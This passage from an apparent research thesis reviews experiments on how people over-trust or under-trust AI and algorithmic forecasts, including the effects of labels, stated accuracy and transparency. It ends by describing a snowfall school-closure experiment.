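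People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the astrologer's. Belief in AI predictions also rose with paranormal beliefs, by roughly 1.6 points between the lowest and highest scorers. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "rational superstition", in which intuition drives belief in AI more than critical evaluation does. A simpler explanation is that some people accept predictions of any kind more readily, or give higher ratings on questionnaires in general. Either tendency would make the ratings of all three sources rise and fall together. The experiment also found no clear effect of an analytic thinking style, but participants had nothing they could use to evaluate the predictions. Because all the predictions were fake, believing one was always an error, and the results don't show whether the believers would have been worse at telling sound predictions from fake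 ones.

### How a label changes the response to a failure

Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, compared how people responded to a large error by a tool labeled "AI" or "algorithmic". In three online experiments, people made 12 forecasts with the help of a system. Half believed the system was AI and half believed it was algorithmic, but both groups received the same forecasts. These were almost perfect in every round except the sixth, when the system missed by about 20%. After each round, participants rated their confidence in the system from 0 to 100.

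After the error, the "AI" system had the higher ratings in all three experiments. The ratings were 67 to 57 among 286 people predicting students' grades, 67 to 63 among 657 people predicting stock or cryptocurrency prices, and 65 to 60 among 561 people predicting only stock prices. Trust in the "AI" system also recovered faster in the grades experiment and for stock prices in the 657-person experiment.

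The labels came with descriptions saying that the AI system learned from data and the algorithmic system followed fixed rules, so participants may have responded to the descriptions rather than the labels. That response would make sense, because a system that learns might correct a fault that a fixed rule would repeat. Participants in the grades experiment did think the algorithmic system was more likely to repeat a fault, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. Candrian and Scherer also argue that the label stops mattering when the task is hard, since the difference between labels was significant for stocks (66 to 59) but not for cryptocurrencies (68 to 65). However, these two differences were not significantly different from each other, so the claim about hard tasks remains a conjecture.

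This experiment comes closer than the other label experiments to showing that people react less strongly to errors from a system they consider credible. But the participants already knew the outcome. The label affected what they concluded about the system from an obvious failure, and the experiment didn't test whether they could have recognised the bad forecast beforehand. The milder reaction was also reasonable, because the system was nearly perfect in 11 of the 12 rounds. If the ratings can be read roughly as probabilities, participants who believed they had an "AI" gave trust ratings closer to the system's actual reliability.

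Candrian and Scherer cite earlier research in which users expected automation to be nearly perfect and lost trust quickly when it failed, especially if it failed early or on a task that people find easy. Expecting near-perfection helps to explain why trust fell so far, because it makes a single error stronger evidence that the tool is bad. For example, a user might be 95% sure that a tool is good and think that a bad one would be wrong 40% of the time. If the user expects a good tool to be wrong once in a hundred forecasts, one error should reduce that confidence to 32%. If the user expects a good tool to be wrong once in ten, one error should reduce it only to 83%. Users who abandon a tool after one mistake may therefore be reasoning well from an exaggerated idea of what good tools can do. A glowing reputation may not always protect a tool from criticism, because it may help errors go unquestioned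 when users cannot see them but make users react more strongly to the first error they notice.

### When people know how accurate an AI is

A stated accuracy rate gives a tool a more specific reputation than a label does. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to decide whether written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. The task was lie detection, not forecasting, but it had the same structure. For each of ten accounts, participants saw a fictitious AI's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true) and gave their own answer on the same scale. Half were told that the AI was 54% accurate, and half that it was 89% accurate.

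People's answers stayed closer to the verdicts of the more accurate AI. When it classified an account as a lie, their answers were on average 17 points further towards "true" than its verdict, compared with 22 points for the less accurate AI. When it classified an account as true, their answers were 3 points further towards "lie", compared with 8.

They also departed further from the AI when it was more confident, especially when it was confident that somebody had lied. Loconte and colleagues interpret this as a rejection of confident accusations, and suggest that people hesitate to call someone a liar. But a similar pattern could arise if participants ignored the AI's confidence. A participant who answered 20 every time, mildly in favour of truth, would be 25 points away from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 65 points away from a confident one at −45, but never more than 30 points from a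 verdict of "true". The interaction between accuracy, confidence and verdict was no longer significant when Loconte and colleagues put back the 120 people they had excluded, nearly all for failing attention checks.

They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true account is rated as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People with the accurate AI scored 0.76, whereas the AI alone scored 0.90. People with the inaccurate AI scored 0.57, which was not significantly better than the AI's own 0.54. The 0.76 measures how well people detected lies, not how well they detected the AI's mistakes. A person who mixed each of the AI's verdicts with a guess, without knowing which verdicts were wrong, would also score between 0.5 and 0.90.

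The results show that departing from the accurate AI's judgments did more harm than good, so incredulity was the more serious error in that group. These participants rated their own performance slightly above the AI's, at 5.95 on a scale from 1 (the AI is better) to 10 (I am better). Loconte and colleagues cite earlier research in which unaided people performed at about chance level on such tasks, so most participants had no good reason to think they were better than the AI.

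A direct test of whether credibility reduces sensitivity, the ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, must vary credibility and accuracy independently. Loconte and colleagues varied them together. The AI with a stated accuracy of 89% was right 89% of the time, so participants who followed it more were right to do so. To separate the two, researchers would need to tell some people "89%" while giving them the 54% AI's verdicts, and tell others "54%" while giving them the 89% AI's verdicts. If reputation alone reduced sensitivity, people told the higher figure would be worse at distinguishing right verdicts from wrong ones, whichever AI they had.

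### A poor algorithm that people used anyway

In an online experiment reported in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2022), 288 students at Osaka University predicted the prices of American shares 30 days ahead, then saw an algorithm's forecasts for the same shares. The instructions gave the algorithm's average error, which was 4.9% for half of the students and 18.4% for the others. Students who practised first had an average error of about 8%, so the first algorithm was more accurate than they were and the second was much less accurate. In one task, students had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's. In another, they could submit any number. Their bonus depended on the accuracy of one of their 20 final forecasts, chosen at random.

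Students without practice relied significantly more on the good algorithm than on the poor one when they had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. They chose the good algorithm's forecast 62% of the time and the poor algorithm's 48% of the time. The abstract emphasises the lack of a significant difference, which is true of students without practice who could submit any number. They moved about halfway towards the algorithm's forecast in both cases, with weights of 0.52 for the good algorithm and 0.47 for the poor one.

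A weight of one half is far too much for the poor algorithm. If average error is a fair measure of precision and the student's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's, the best weights are about 0.73 for the good algorithm and 0.16 for the poor one. But the errors are probably related, because an unexpected market movement causes errors in both forecasts. Once the correlation reaches about 0.43, the best weight for the poor algorithm is zero. Tse and colleagues found that students would have been better off ignoring the poor algorithm. In the task that forced a choice, students who had the poor algorithm and no practice began with an average error of 8.2% and finished with 10.3%.

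These students knew that the algorithm had an 18.4% error rate, but had nothing to compare it with. They rated their own forecasts as slightly less accurate than the algorithm's. They made this gullibility error about the tool because they underestimated themselves, not because they overestimated the algorithm's record. Practice corrected the error in other students, who first made ten forecasts and saw either their own results or both their own and the algorithm's.

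| | No practice | Practice, own results only | Practice, own and algorithm's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the good algorithm's forecast | 62% | 48% | 55% |
| Chose the poor algorithm's forecast | 48% | 20% | 28% |
| d' between the two algorithms | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Weight on the good algorithm when free to adjust | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the poor algorithm when free to adjust | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

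The choices in the top two rows are acceptance rates, so we can calculate d' from them in the same way as for good and bad forecasts. It roughly doubles with practice, which means students became better at distinguishing the good algorithm from the poor one. They also became less willing to use either algorithm, which is a change in their acceptance threshold. These figures are averages over different groups of people, so they are only a rough guide. The improvement is in judging whole tools, and it does not show that anyone could recognise which of an algorithm's individual forecasts were bad.

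Both errors persisted. In the task that forced a choice, students who knew from practice that they were better than the poor algorithm still used it often enough to raise their average error from 6.6% to 7.8%. Students who had just learned that the good algorithm was better than they were chose it less often than students who had learned nothing, which Tse and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. However, they estimate that relying more on the good algorithm would not have improved forecasts significantly.

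The experiment separated reputation from track record in one respect, by accident. The stated error rates came from a large set of test data, but the poor algorithm's error on the ten practice stocks happened to be only 10.1%, compared with its stated rate of 18.4%. Students who saw these results chose its forecasts 28% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had only the stated rate. When students could submit any number, seeing the results made no difference. Ten good results therefore only partly offset a much larger body of evidence.

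### Abandoning a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, provides the best-known evidence for the opposite error, and its title is their term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a superior algorithm. In five studies, about 2,400 participants predicted either how successful business-school students had been or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human was the participant in four studies and a previous participant in the fifth. Before choosing, participants saw how the model had performed on 10 or 15 cases, how the human had performed, both, or neither.

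The model was better in every study. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger with the students and 90–97% larger with the airline passengers. Yet people who had seen both perform were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen the model's results. The strength of this effect varied a good deal. Expressed as a correlation between 0 and 1, calculated from the published test statistics, it was 0.38 in the first study with the students and 0.23 in the study with another participant's forecasts, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies, where the model's advantage was greatest. Most of the people who had seen both perform had seen the model win. If we count only them, the correlations fall to between 0.09 and 0.29, and the smallest is no longer statistically significant.

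Confidence ratings suggest how seeing a model's results changes people's acceptance of its forecasts. In the first study, people who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for people who had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves, even though they missed a student's percentile rank by about 27 points on average and the model missed by about 23. Anyone who had expected a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect would still have been surprised by errors as large as the model's.

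Because the model was always better, losing confidence in it was always a mistake. With a worse model, the same loss of confidence would have corrected a gullibility error, as it did for the students in Osaka. Dietvorst and colleagues show that experience can lower acceptance of a good tool, but not whether it makes people harsher on all tools or better at telling good tools from poor ones. Participants also had to choose one forecaster in advance, so the studies don't show how they would have treated individual forecasts.

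Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation. According to Tse and colleagues, people showed it when they estimated someone's weight, predicted a song's rank or judged how attractive one person would find another. This finding is easier to reconcile with algorithm aversion than the names suggest, because Logg and colleagues gave no information about how well the algorithm performed. In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues that offered another participant's forecasts, people who had seen no results also relied more on the model than on the human. Logg and colleagues add that some apparent aversion to algorithms may be a general preference for one's own judgement over any advice.

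Experts seem more reluctant than lay people to rely on algorithms. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters discounted an algorithm's advice, while lay participants did not. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on algorithmic forecasts and performed worse as a result. That drop in performance makes the study better support than ratings alone for Tseng and Fogg's suggestion that experts lean towards incredulity. The study doesn't show how experts would have treated a bad algorithm.

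### Forecasters who could sometimes tell

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied volunteers in an eight-month tournament on political and economic questions, such as the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar on a particular day. Some forecasters saw a statistical model's prediction and others saw only historical data. Those who saw the prediction didn't record a guess beforehand, so the researchers estimated what it would have been from the other group's forecasts. On average, forecasters who saw the model's prediction gave it a weight of 0.14 and their own view a weight of 0.86.

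Such a low weight may not be an incredulity error. The models were not reliably better than the people, and simulations by Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that it was sensible for people to rely mainly on themselves unless they had a strong reason to expect the model to be more accurate. The method also cannot separate distrust of the model from people's confidence in their own forecasts.

Abeliuk and colleagues calculated how "helpful" the model was on each question, meaning the share of people it outperformed. Forecasters could not know this figure in advance, but they gave the model more weight when it was more helpful. This effect came mostly from the more skilled half, whom the researchers had identified from 126 other questions. For them, a rise of one standard deviation in helpfulness increased the model's weight by about 0.05. For the less skilled half, the increase was about 0.015,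 which was not statistically significant. Skilled forecasters also gave the model about twice as much weight overall. In this study, then, greater acceptance of the model's advice went with better judgement about when to accept it, not with poorer error detection. Abeliuk and colleagues caution that they cannot tell what causes this relationship. Recognising a helpful model may make people accurate, or accurate people may find it easier to recognise one.

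The only information about credibility in the study was the models' past performance. Forecasters gave less weight to models that had performed badly on earlier questions, but the study did not assign good and bad reputations at random. Forecasters also gave more weight to models that agreed with what they would have predicted themselves, and this effect was stronger among less skilled forecasters. Agreement is a poor guide to a forecast's quality when the forecaster's own view is wrong. In the simulations, favouring models that agreed reduced accuracy when the models were bad and had little effect when they were good.

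### How common each error is

The design of an experiment largely determines which error it can find. Lee and colleagues gave people only worthless predictions, so the only possible error was gullibility. In the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people could err only by refusing the model, because it was always the better choice. We therefore can't learn from either result which mistake people make more often, and titles that mention aversion or superstition make the results seem to disagree more than they do.

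A fairer comparison needs both good and bad advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, users who disagreed with the AI rejected 66% of its correct answers (incredulity errors) and accepted 20% of its wrong ones (gullibility errors). They were about three times as likely to reject a correct answer as to accept a wrong one. The number of each error also depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree. At these rates, if the AI is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, users make about 40 incredulity errors and 8 gullibility errors. If it is right in only 15, they make about 10 and 17. The two errors are equally common when the AI is right in about 23% of disagreements.

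All of these rates, though, come from cases where people disagreed with the forecast. An official who opens the snowfall display with no idea how much snow to expect has no basis for disagreeing, and may be much more gullible than the averages suggest.

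## Whether explaining a tool makes people accept more of its errors

If a program shows how it reached its snow forecast, an official who has no idea how much snow to expect might find reasons to doubt the forecast. The explanation might instead reassure the official, who would then check less and miss more mistakes. Researchers call such information "transparency", a broad term for whatever users can see of a tool's data, workings, confidence or limits.

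*Credibility and Computing Technology* (Tseng and Fogg, 1999) cites early studies with conflicting results on whether people find a computer more credible when they know more about it. In *Is Knowing More Really Better?* (Bauhs and Cooke, 1994), people who knew more found the computer less credible, while other researchers found the opposite. Bauhs and Cooke studied expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist's advice) and what users know about how they were developed.

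Both findings could be right, because users should believe a program less if they learn that its rules came from a careless developer and more if they came from a good one. Credibility ratings can't show which users were mistaken. Finding that out requires experiments in which people see the same forecasts, good and bad, with and without an explanation.

### Clear and opaque models of apartment prices

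*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four experiments of this kind, in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a statistical model. Everyone could see eight features of each apartment, such as floor area and distance from the subway. Some participants had a "clear" model, which displayed its formula, and others had a black box, which displayed only the predicted price. The model used either two of the features or all eight. In both versions, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The two versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, so any difference in participants' behaviour came almost entirely from how the model looked.

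The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning their true prices, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Before each of these estimates, those with a model guessed what it would predict and then saw its prediction. The first ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The last two were always a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced both because it added the full amount for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

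On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict. They were also slightly more confident in its predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's, even though people in every group would have been more accurate on average if they had copied it.

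People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to its inflated price for the invented apartment than people with a black box did, so they were less likely to correct a large mistake. On the ordinary apartments, seeing the formula made no difference to how closely people followed the model, at least when the formula was simple. If seeing the formula had only raised people's acceptance threshold, they would have followed the model more closely there too. It seems more likely that it made them less sensitive to forecast error.

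That conclusion needs some caution. The comparison on ordinary apartments set the two-feature clear model against the eight-feature black box, while the one on the invented apartment set both clear models against both black boxes. On ordinary apartments, people with the eight-feature clear model followed the model slightly less than the others did. Each person also saw only two unusual cases, far too few to calculate individual sensitivity. An invented apartment has no true price, so the best evidence that the model's figure was too high, apart from common sense about the value of bathrooms, is that people without a model gave lower estimates than people with one.

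The results for the real apartment with two bathrooms are harder to interpret. People with a clear model made significantly larger errors in estimating its price, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction. When an estimate lay between the true price and the model's prediction, each dollar further from the true price was a dollar closer to the prediction, so the two measures should have nearly agreed. They did in the second experiment, where both differences were in the same direction, although only the difference in pricing errors was statistically significant.

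The researchers ran the other three experiments to find out why transparency had this effect. The table shows how much closer people with a clear model stayed to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | How much closer users of a clear model stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
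| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before meeting the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4 | 800 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | 0.37 (without a warning) |

These effects are modest. A difference of 0.37 means that if we picked one user of each kind at random, the user with the clear model would be closer to the inflated price about 60% of the time.

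The second experiment shows that people's unfamiliarity with New York prices did not cause the harm from transparency. In the third, participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew that a model existed, then went through the apartments again with its predictions, and the harm disappeared. The weight of advice was also about the same for the simple clear model and the complex black box, and relabelling the black box a "human expert" did not change it.

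In the fourth experiment, a red message above each unusual apartment told some participants that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd. The message moved people away from the model's inflated prices. Users of the clear model again stayed closer to those prices than users of the black box when there was no message, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups when the message appeared. They concluded that it neutralised the effect. That is convincing for the apartment in the table, where the difference fell from 0.37 to zero. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, the difference fell from about 0.35 to 0.16, a drop that chance could easily explain.

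### Telling people how often a tool raises false alarms

Disclosing a tool's error rate is another form of transparency, and might be expected to make people warier. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people at a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. An automated aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Both of its settings gave the right answer for 83 of 100 images. On the cautious setting, it raised false alarms on 6 of the 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. On the other, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. The experimenters told only one of two groups which setting was in use and what its false-alarm rate was (12% or 24%).

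People who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more, and Knocton and colleagues found no sign that the size of the rate mattered. The script described the rate as a percentage "of the trials", when it was a percentage of the images without mines. Anyone who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were, yet trust was still higher among people given the figure. The evidence is not strong, because the difference in trust only just reached statistical significance.

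Trusting both settings equally was reasonable, because each made 17 mistakes per 100 images. The extra trust was less clearly reasonable, because later in the session participants were right 84% of the time without the aid, compared with 81% and 82% with it.

Disclosure did not change how well people told mines from harmless objects. This measures their sensitivity to mines, not to the aid's errors, and the averages do not show how often they accepted a false alarm. One hint that disclosure helped is that uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid raised more alarms, while informed participants hardly changed. The informed participants may have allowed for the extra alarms. If so, disclosure raised trust and also made people less easily swayed.

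### Explanations that reduced the use of good advice

Other experiments have found that explanations can lower reliance, or raise trust without raising reliance. *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies with different results. Suresh and colleagues (2020) found that people who received more information about a machine-learning system followed its recommendations more than people who received only the recommendations. Goodwin and colleagues (2013) found that people in a forecasting task might say they trusted a model more when it came with an explanation, yet not move their forecasts towards its advice.

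In Altintas and colleagues' experiment, 609 participants played the manager of a bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order. In 30 of the rounds, most of them could keep their own order or switch to one recommended by an AI. Some received only the recommendation and general information about AI. Others were also told why the AI was designed as it was, shown a decision tree of how it calculated each order, or both. Another group saw the AI's total profit next to their own.

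| Information about the AI | Share of recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| General information only | 45% |
| Why it was designed that way | 47% |
| How it calculated the order | 40% |
| Both explanations | 36% |
| Its profits so far | 48% |

The drop from 45% to 36% was statistically significant, while the drop to 40% was borderline. These were incredulity errors about the tool, since only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI, and on average people would have made about 10% more profit by always following it. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the calculation led people to believe they could do it better themselves, which they call "computational overconfidence". They did not test this belief directly. The drop for the decision tree was larger when demand was steady (40% to 30%) than when it varied widely (50% to 46%), which fits their explanation if steady demand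 makes the calculation look easy, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

Participants relied on the AI more but trusted it less when demand was less predictable. They followed 48% of its recommendations when demand varied widely and 38% when it was steady, but afterwards they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 7 with variable demand and 4.8 with steady demand. When demand is unpredictable, even the best order often looks wrong the next day, so people may have lost confidence in both the AI and themselves.

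An explanation can also disappoint people and make them rely less on good advice. In another experiment, online participants forecast the demand for ten products, saw an algorithm's forecast for each and then revised their own. Demand fluctuated around a constant level, so the best available forecast was the average of the past ten periods. All participants saw the same advice. Those given no explanation of the method gave the advice a weight of 0.49. Those told that the algorithm took an average gave it a weight of 0.37, and their final forecasts had 21% larger errors than those of the group without an explanation. They also left their own forecast unchanged in 42% of cases, compared with 23% for that group. A third group read that a neural network had produced the forecasts, with enough detail to reproduce the calculation, and followed the advice more than the group without an explanation.

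The people who received the simple explanation understood the algorithm best and used it least. They objected that it was too simple, but nothing more complicated would have forecast better. When the researchers repeated the experiment and told everyone in advance that demand fluctuated around a constant level, the simple explanation no longer reduced the weight people gave to the advice. Knowing this about demand let them see that an average was good enough. In both experiments, people used the algorithm less if they thought it too simple for the job, but not if they thought it too complicated.

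The advice in the bread experiment and the demand experiments was consistently good, so they did not test whether explanations help people notice errors. They do rule out the general claim that explaining a tool makes people less critical of it, because some explanations gave people a reason to reject advice they should have taken.

### Four ways an explanation could hide an error

People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, regardless of its content. Knocton and colleagues' experiment fits this idea best, since people trusted the aid more after hearing about its false alarms, and a higher false-alarm rate did not cancel the effect. Altintas and colleagues also cite a study by Gönül and colleagues (2006) in which long explanations were more effective, as were explanations with more informative content. If length persuades people independently of content,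 they are responding partly to how an explanation looks. But people did respond to content in the demand experiment, where describing the same advice as coming from an average or from a neural network had opposite effects. A further test could add an empty explanation, such as "the model reached this figure by analysing the data". If people accepted as many bad forecasts with that sentence as with a real formula, the formula's content could not be the cause. None of the experiments described here included such a condition, so they cannot show how much of the effect comes from appearance.

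Details about the tool may also distract people from the case, which is the explanation *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* favours. Someone reading coefficients may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. This fits the first two experiments, where people performed worst on ordinary apartments with the eight-feature formula, which gave them the most to read. It also fits the fourth, where a warning message helped. However, a warning would help people who had overlooked the problem for any reason, including those who saw the bathrooms and assumed the model had allowed for them. And if overload were the main cause, people should have missed many more of the large mistakes with the eight-feature formula than with the two-feature one. The researchers found no strong effect of the number of features on error detection, and the harm in their fourth experiment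 came from a formula with only two features.

A coherent explanation may also make the output seem checked. Imagine a snowfall display that reads "0.2 inches of water × 10 = 2 inches of snow". The official checks the multiplication, finds it correct and feels that the forecast has passed a test. But this only confirms that the program followed its own method. If it should have started from 0.8 inches of water, the forecast is still six inches too low. People with the two-feature apartment formula could likewise reproduce the model's price themselves. They were more confident in the model than people with the complex black box in the first experiment, but not significantly so in the second, and the large mistakes went uncorrected in both. Older research on clinical judgement and on predicting sports results found that extra information can make people more confident without making them more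 accurate, though a study of baseball predictions found that it increased both. These findings make the idea plausible, but no experiment here measured whether participants believed that they had checked anything.

The last possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency of a number people have already seen to pull their later estimates towards it. Participants with any model, clear or opaque, gave higher prices for the unusual apartments than participants without one. Anchoring on the forecast can therefore explain why a bad forecast does harm, but not by itself why showing the formula makes the harm worse. The researchers suggested that participants could also have anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction, which stayed on the screen while they gave their estimates in the first two experiments. Users of a clear model guessed the inflated price quite well, so they had a high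 number in front of them. Users of an opaque model assumed it would allow for the odd layout and guessed too low, so they saw a more sensible number. This may have contributed, but the difference between clear and opaque models remained in the fourth experiment, which removed the guessing step.

The third experiment seems to support the anchoring and attention accounts equally well. Committing to an estimate first removed the harm, as anchoring would predict, but people had by then already looked at every apartment without a model to distract them. Their practice session was also shorter and didn't include a model.

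In a pilot for that experiment, people estimated each apartment's price, saw the model's prediction and revised their estimate before going on to the next apartment. Those with the two-feature formula began to give first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions than other people's were, before they had seen the prediction for that apartment. The weight of advice would not measure this influence. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the formula. This could be useful when the model is good, but it also means that a user's own judgement is no longer an independent check, because someone who has learned to add $350,000 for every bathroom will repeat the model's mistake without seeing its answer.

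The evidence supports inattention and anchoring somewhat better than the other accounts, mainly because the apartment experiments varied the display and the order of events to test those two. It does not settle which account is right, and more than one may be true.

### The evidence that transparency reduces errors

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) provides the best evidence against the worry that explaining a tool makes people accept more of its errors. According to Short, this analysis of pooled experiments found that adding or increasing transparency raised trust and reliance and lowered error rates. It also calculated separate averages for routine work and for cases where the automation failed.

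| | Overall | Routine work | Automation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Most of these effects are large if they are standardised differences, as effect sizes of this kind usually are. The last column matters most for gullibility errors. On average, transparency reduced people's errors when the automation failed, whereas it should have increased them if it merely reassured people. Sargent and colleagues separated failures from routine work, so this benefit doesn't just reflect many easy cases outweighing a few hard ones.

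The column is still odd because dependence rose more during failures than during routine work, although following a tool that has failed normally leads to a wrong decision. The dependence and error scores may have come from different experiments, or dependence in some experiments may have meant continuing to use a system after it had recovered. Either way, transparency improved accuracy less than half as much during failures as during routine work, but increased trust one and a half times as much.

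The evidence in other reviews is more mixed. Short cites a 2022 literature review by Van de Merwe and colleagues, which found that transparency improved performance overall, but that more transparency was not always better. Short also lists five studies that found no gain in accuracy, the latest by Pharmer and colleagues in 2025, although no study in this literature reported a significant loss. Another meta-analysis, of ten studies, did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency probably helps in some settings, but the benefit may not be as large as the pooled error rates suggest.

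Many of the favourable results come from simulations in which a person directing uninhabited vehicles accepts or rejects an automated recommendation about which one to send on a mission. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. More transparency made them more accurate and increased their trust, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter time limit. The display with more information was still better on average, which is evidence against the idea that extra details always distract people. The result also shows that people need time to use the extra information. Another experiment on the same task found that a more transparent display made decisions faster but not more accurate, although the researchers' combined analysis of their work did find a gain in accuracy.

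The effect of transparency may also depend on how often the tool is wrong. Short describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2024) with uninhabited vehicles, in which the advice was either 65% or 90% reliable. More transparency increased accuracy only with the less reliable advice. A tool that makes more mistakes gives an observant user more to correct, but transparency also made people less likely to reject the less reliable tool's good recommendations. Hussein and colleagues (2020) compared reliabilities of 70% and 90%. They found that transparency improved trust and performance, with no evidence that the benefit depended on reliability.

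### How an average benefit can hide missed errors

An explanation may make people more likely to catch one kind of error and less likely to catch another. Suppose a snowfall tool used by district officials makes 100 bad forecasts. Eighty come from faulty weather stations, and 20 come from unusual storms that the tool's formula handles badly. Without an explanation, officials catch half of each kind and accept the other 50 forecasts. The district then adds a panel showing which stations the tool used and how it combined their readings. Officials now catch 60 of the station errors, because a broken station stands out, but only 5 of the storm errors, because the formula looks sensible and they pay less attention to the storm.

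| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Station faults accepted (of 80) | 40 | 20 |
| Storm errors accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| All bad forecasts accepted | 50 | 35 |

Transparency would reduce gullibility errors by 30% in an experiment with this mixture of errors, but increase them by 50% in an experiment that tested only unusual storms. If a storm error did five times as much harm as a station fault, the panel would raise total harm from 90 to 95 even though it reduced the number of errors.

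Much of the disagreement between the apartment experiments and the meta-analysis probably comes from the choice of cases. The apartment researchers looked for cases that their model would handle badly, put them at the end and measured them separately. Averaging over a more typical mixture of cases would have hidden most of what they found. Their results show that an explanation can make a particular kind of error harder to catch, but the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues shows that this isn't the usual outcome across automation experiments.

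The kind of information also matters, because information helps people catch an error only if it is diagnostic, meaning that it differs between good forecasts and bad ones. The vehicle displays show why the system recommends a particular vehicle and what would happen if the user agreed, so their content changes with the recommendation. The apartment formula, by contrast, was the same on every screen. A general description of how a program works may be accurate and clear, but it doesn't help people spot a bad forecast because it is the same whether the forecast is right or wrong.

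The apartment formula gave users good reason to distrust the prediction, but only if they did the arithmetic. At $350,000 each, three bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the price of a 350-square-foot one-bedroom apartment, while the floor area added only $350,000. The researchers acknowledge that being able to read the formula helped them find apartments that the model would overprice. But they had time and were looking for a weakness, whereas their participants were pricing one apartment after another. Users who see the raw weather data beside a snowfall forecast have a much easier task, because they only have to notice that the two disagree.

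## Two experiments on showing raw data beside a snowfall forecast

Raw data can reveal a bad forecast only if they conflict with it. They do when the program has miscalculated, but not when the weather takes an unexpected turn. A small change in a storm's course can spoil a sound forecast. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2017) published a post about a storm near New York in which mild air moved well inland. If the storm had tracked 50 miles further east, the heavy snow would have been right on the coast.

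The same data can therefore reveal one kind of error but not the other. Short ran a separate experiment on each kind. In Experiment 1, the data always agreed with the forecast, as they would if the weather were hard to predict. In Experiment 2, they matched the amount of snow that later fell, as they would if the program had miscalculated. Short expected people who saw the data in Experiment 2 to follow the forecasts less and make better decisions than people who saw the data in Experiment 1.

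### The school-closure task

Students took part online for course credit. They advised an imaginary school that was supposed to close if at least six inches of snow fell. On each trial, they saw a forecast and rated their trust in it on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "completely". They then decided whether to close the school. After that, they learned how much snow had fallen and whether the forecast had pointed to the right decision, and rated their trust again.

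Each student completed ten trials with raw data and ten without, in random order, and rated each forecaster once more at the end of its block. About half of the students had forecasters that were 70% reliable and the rest had ones that were 90% reliable, but nobody told the students these figures. Every forecast that pointed to the wrong decision was off by exactly two inches.

The raw data consisted of four cues. Icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure were red if they pointed to heavy snow and black if they pointed to light snow. A map showed the storm, the school and the wind direction, so that students could judge whether the storm would reach the school. Short drew the displays according to this rule:

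| Cues pointing to heavy snow | Snowfall they represent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2–4 inches |
| 2 | 4–6 inches |
| 3 | 6–8 inches |
| 4 | 8–10 inches |

Students had a key that explained the icons, but they did not know the rule.

### The same trial in both experiments

On the sixth trial with data from the 70% reliable forecaster, the forecast was five inches of snow, but seven fell. In Experiment 1 the display matched the forecast, so two cues pointed to heavy snow and two to light. Even a student who knew the rule would have expected four to six inches and had no reason to doubt the forecast, so keeping the school open was a reasonable decision even though it turned out badly.

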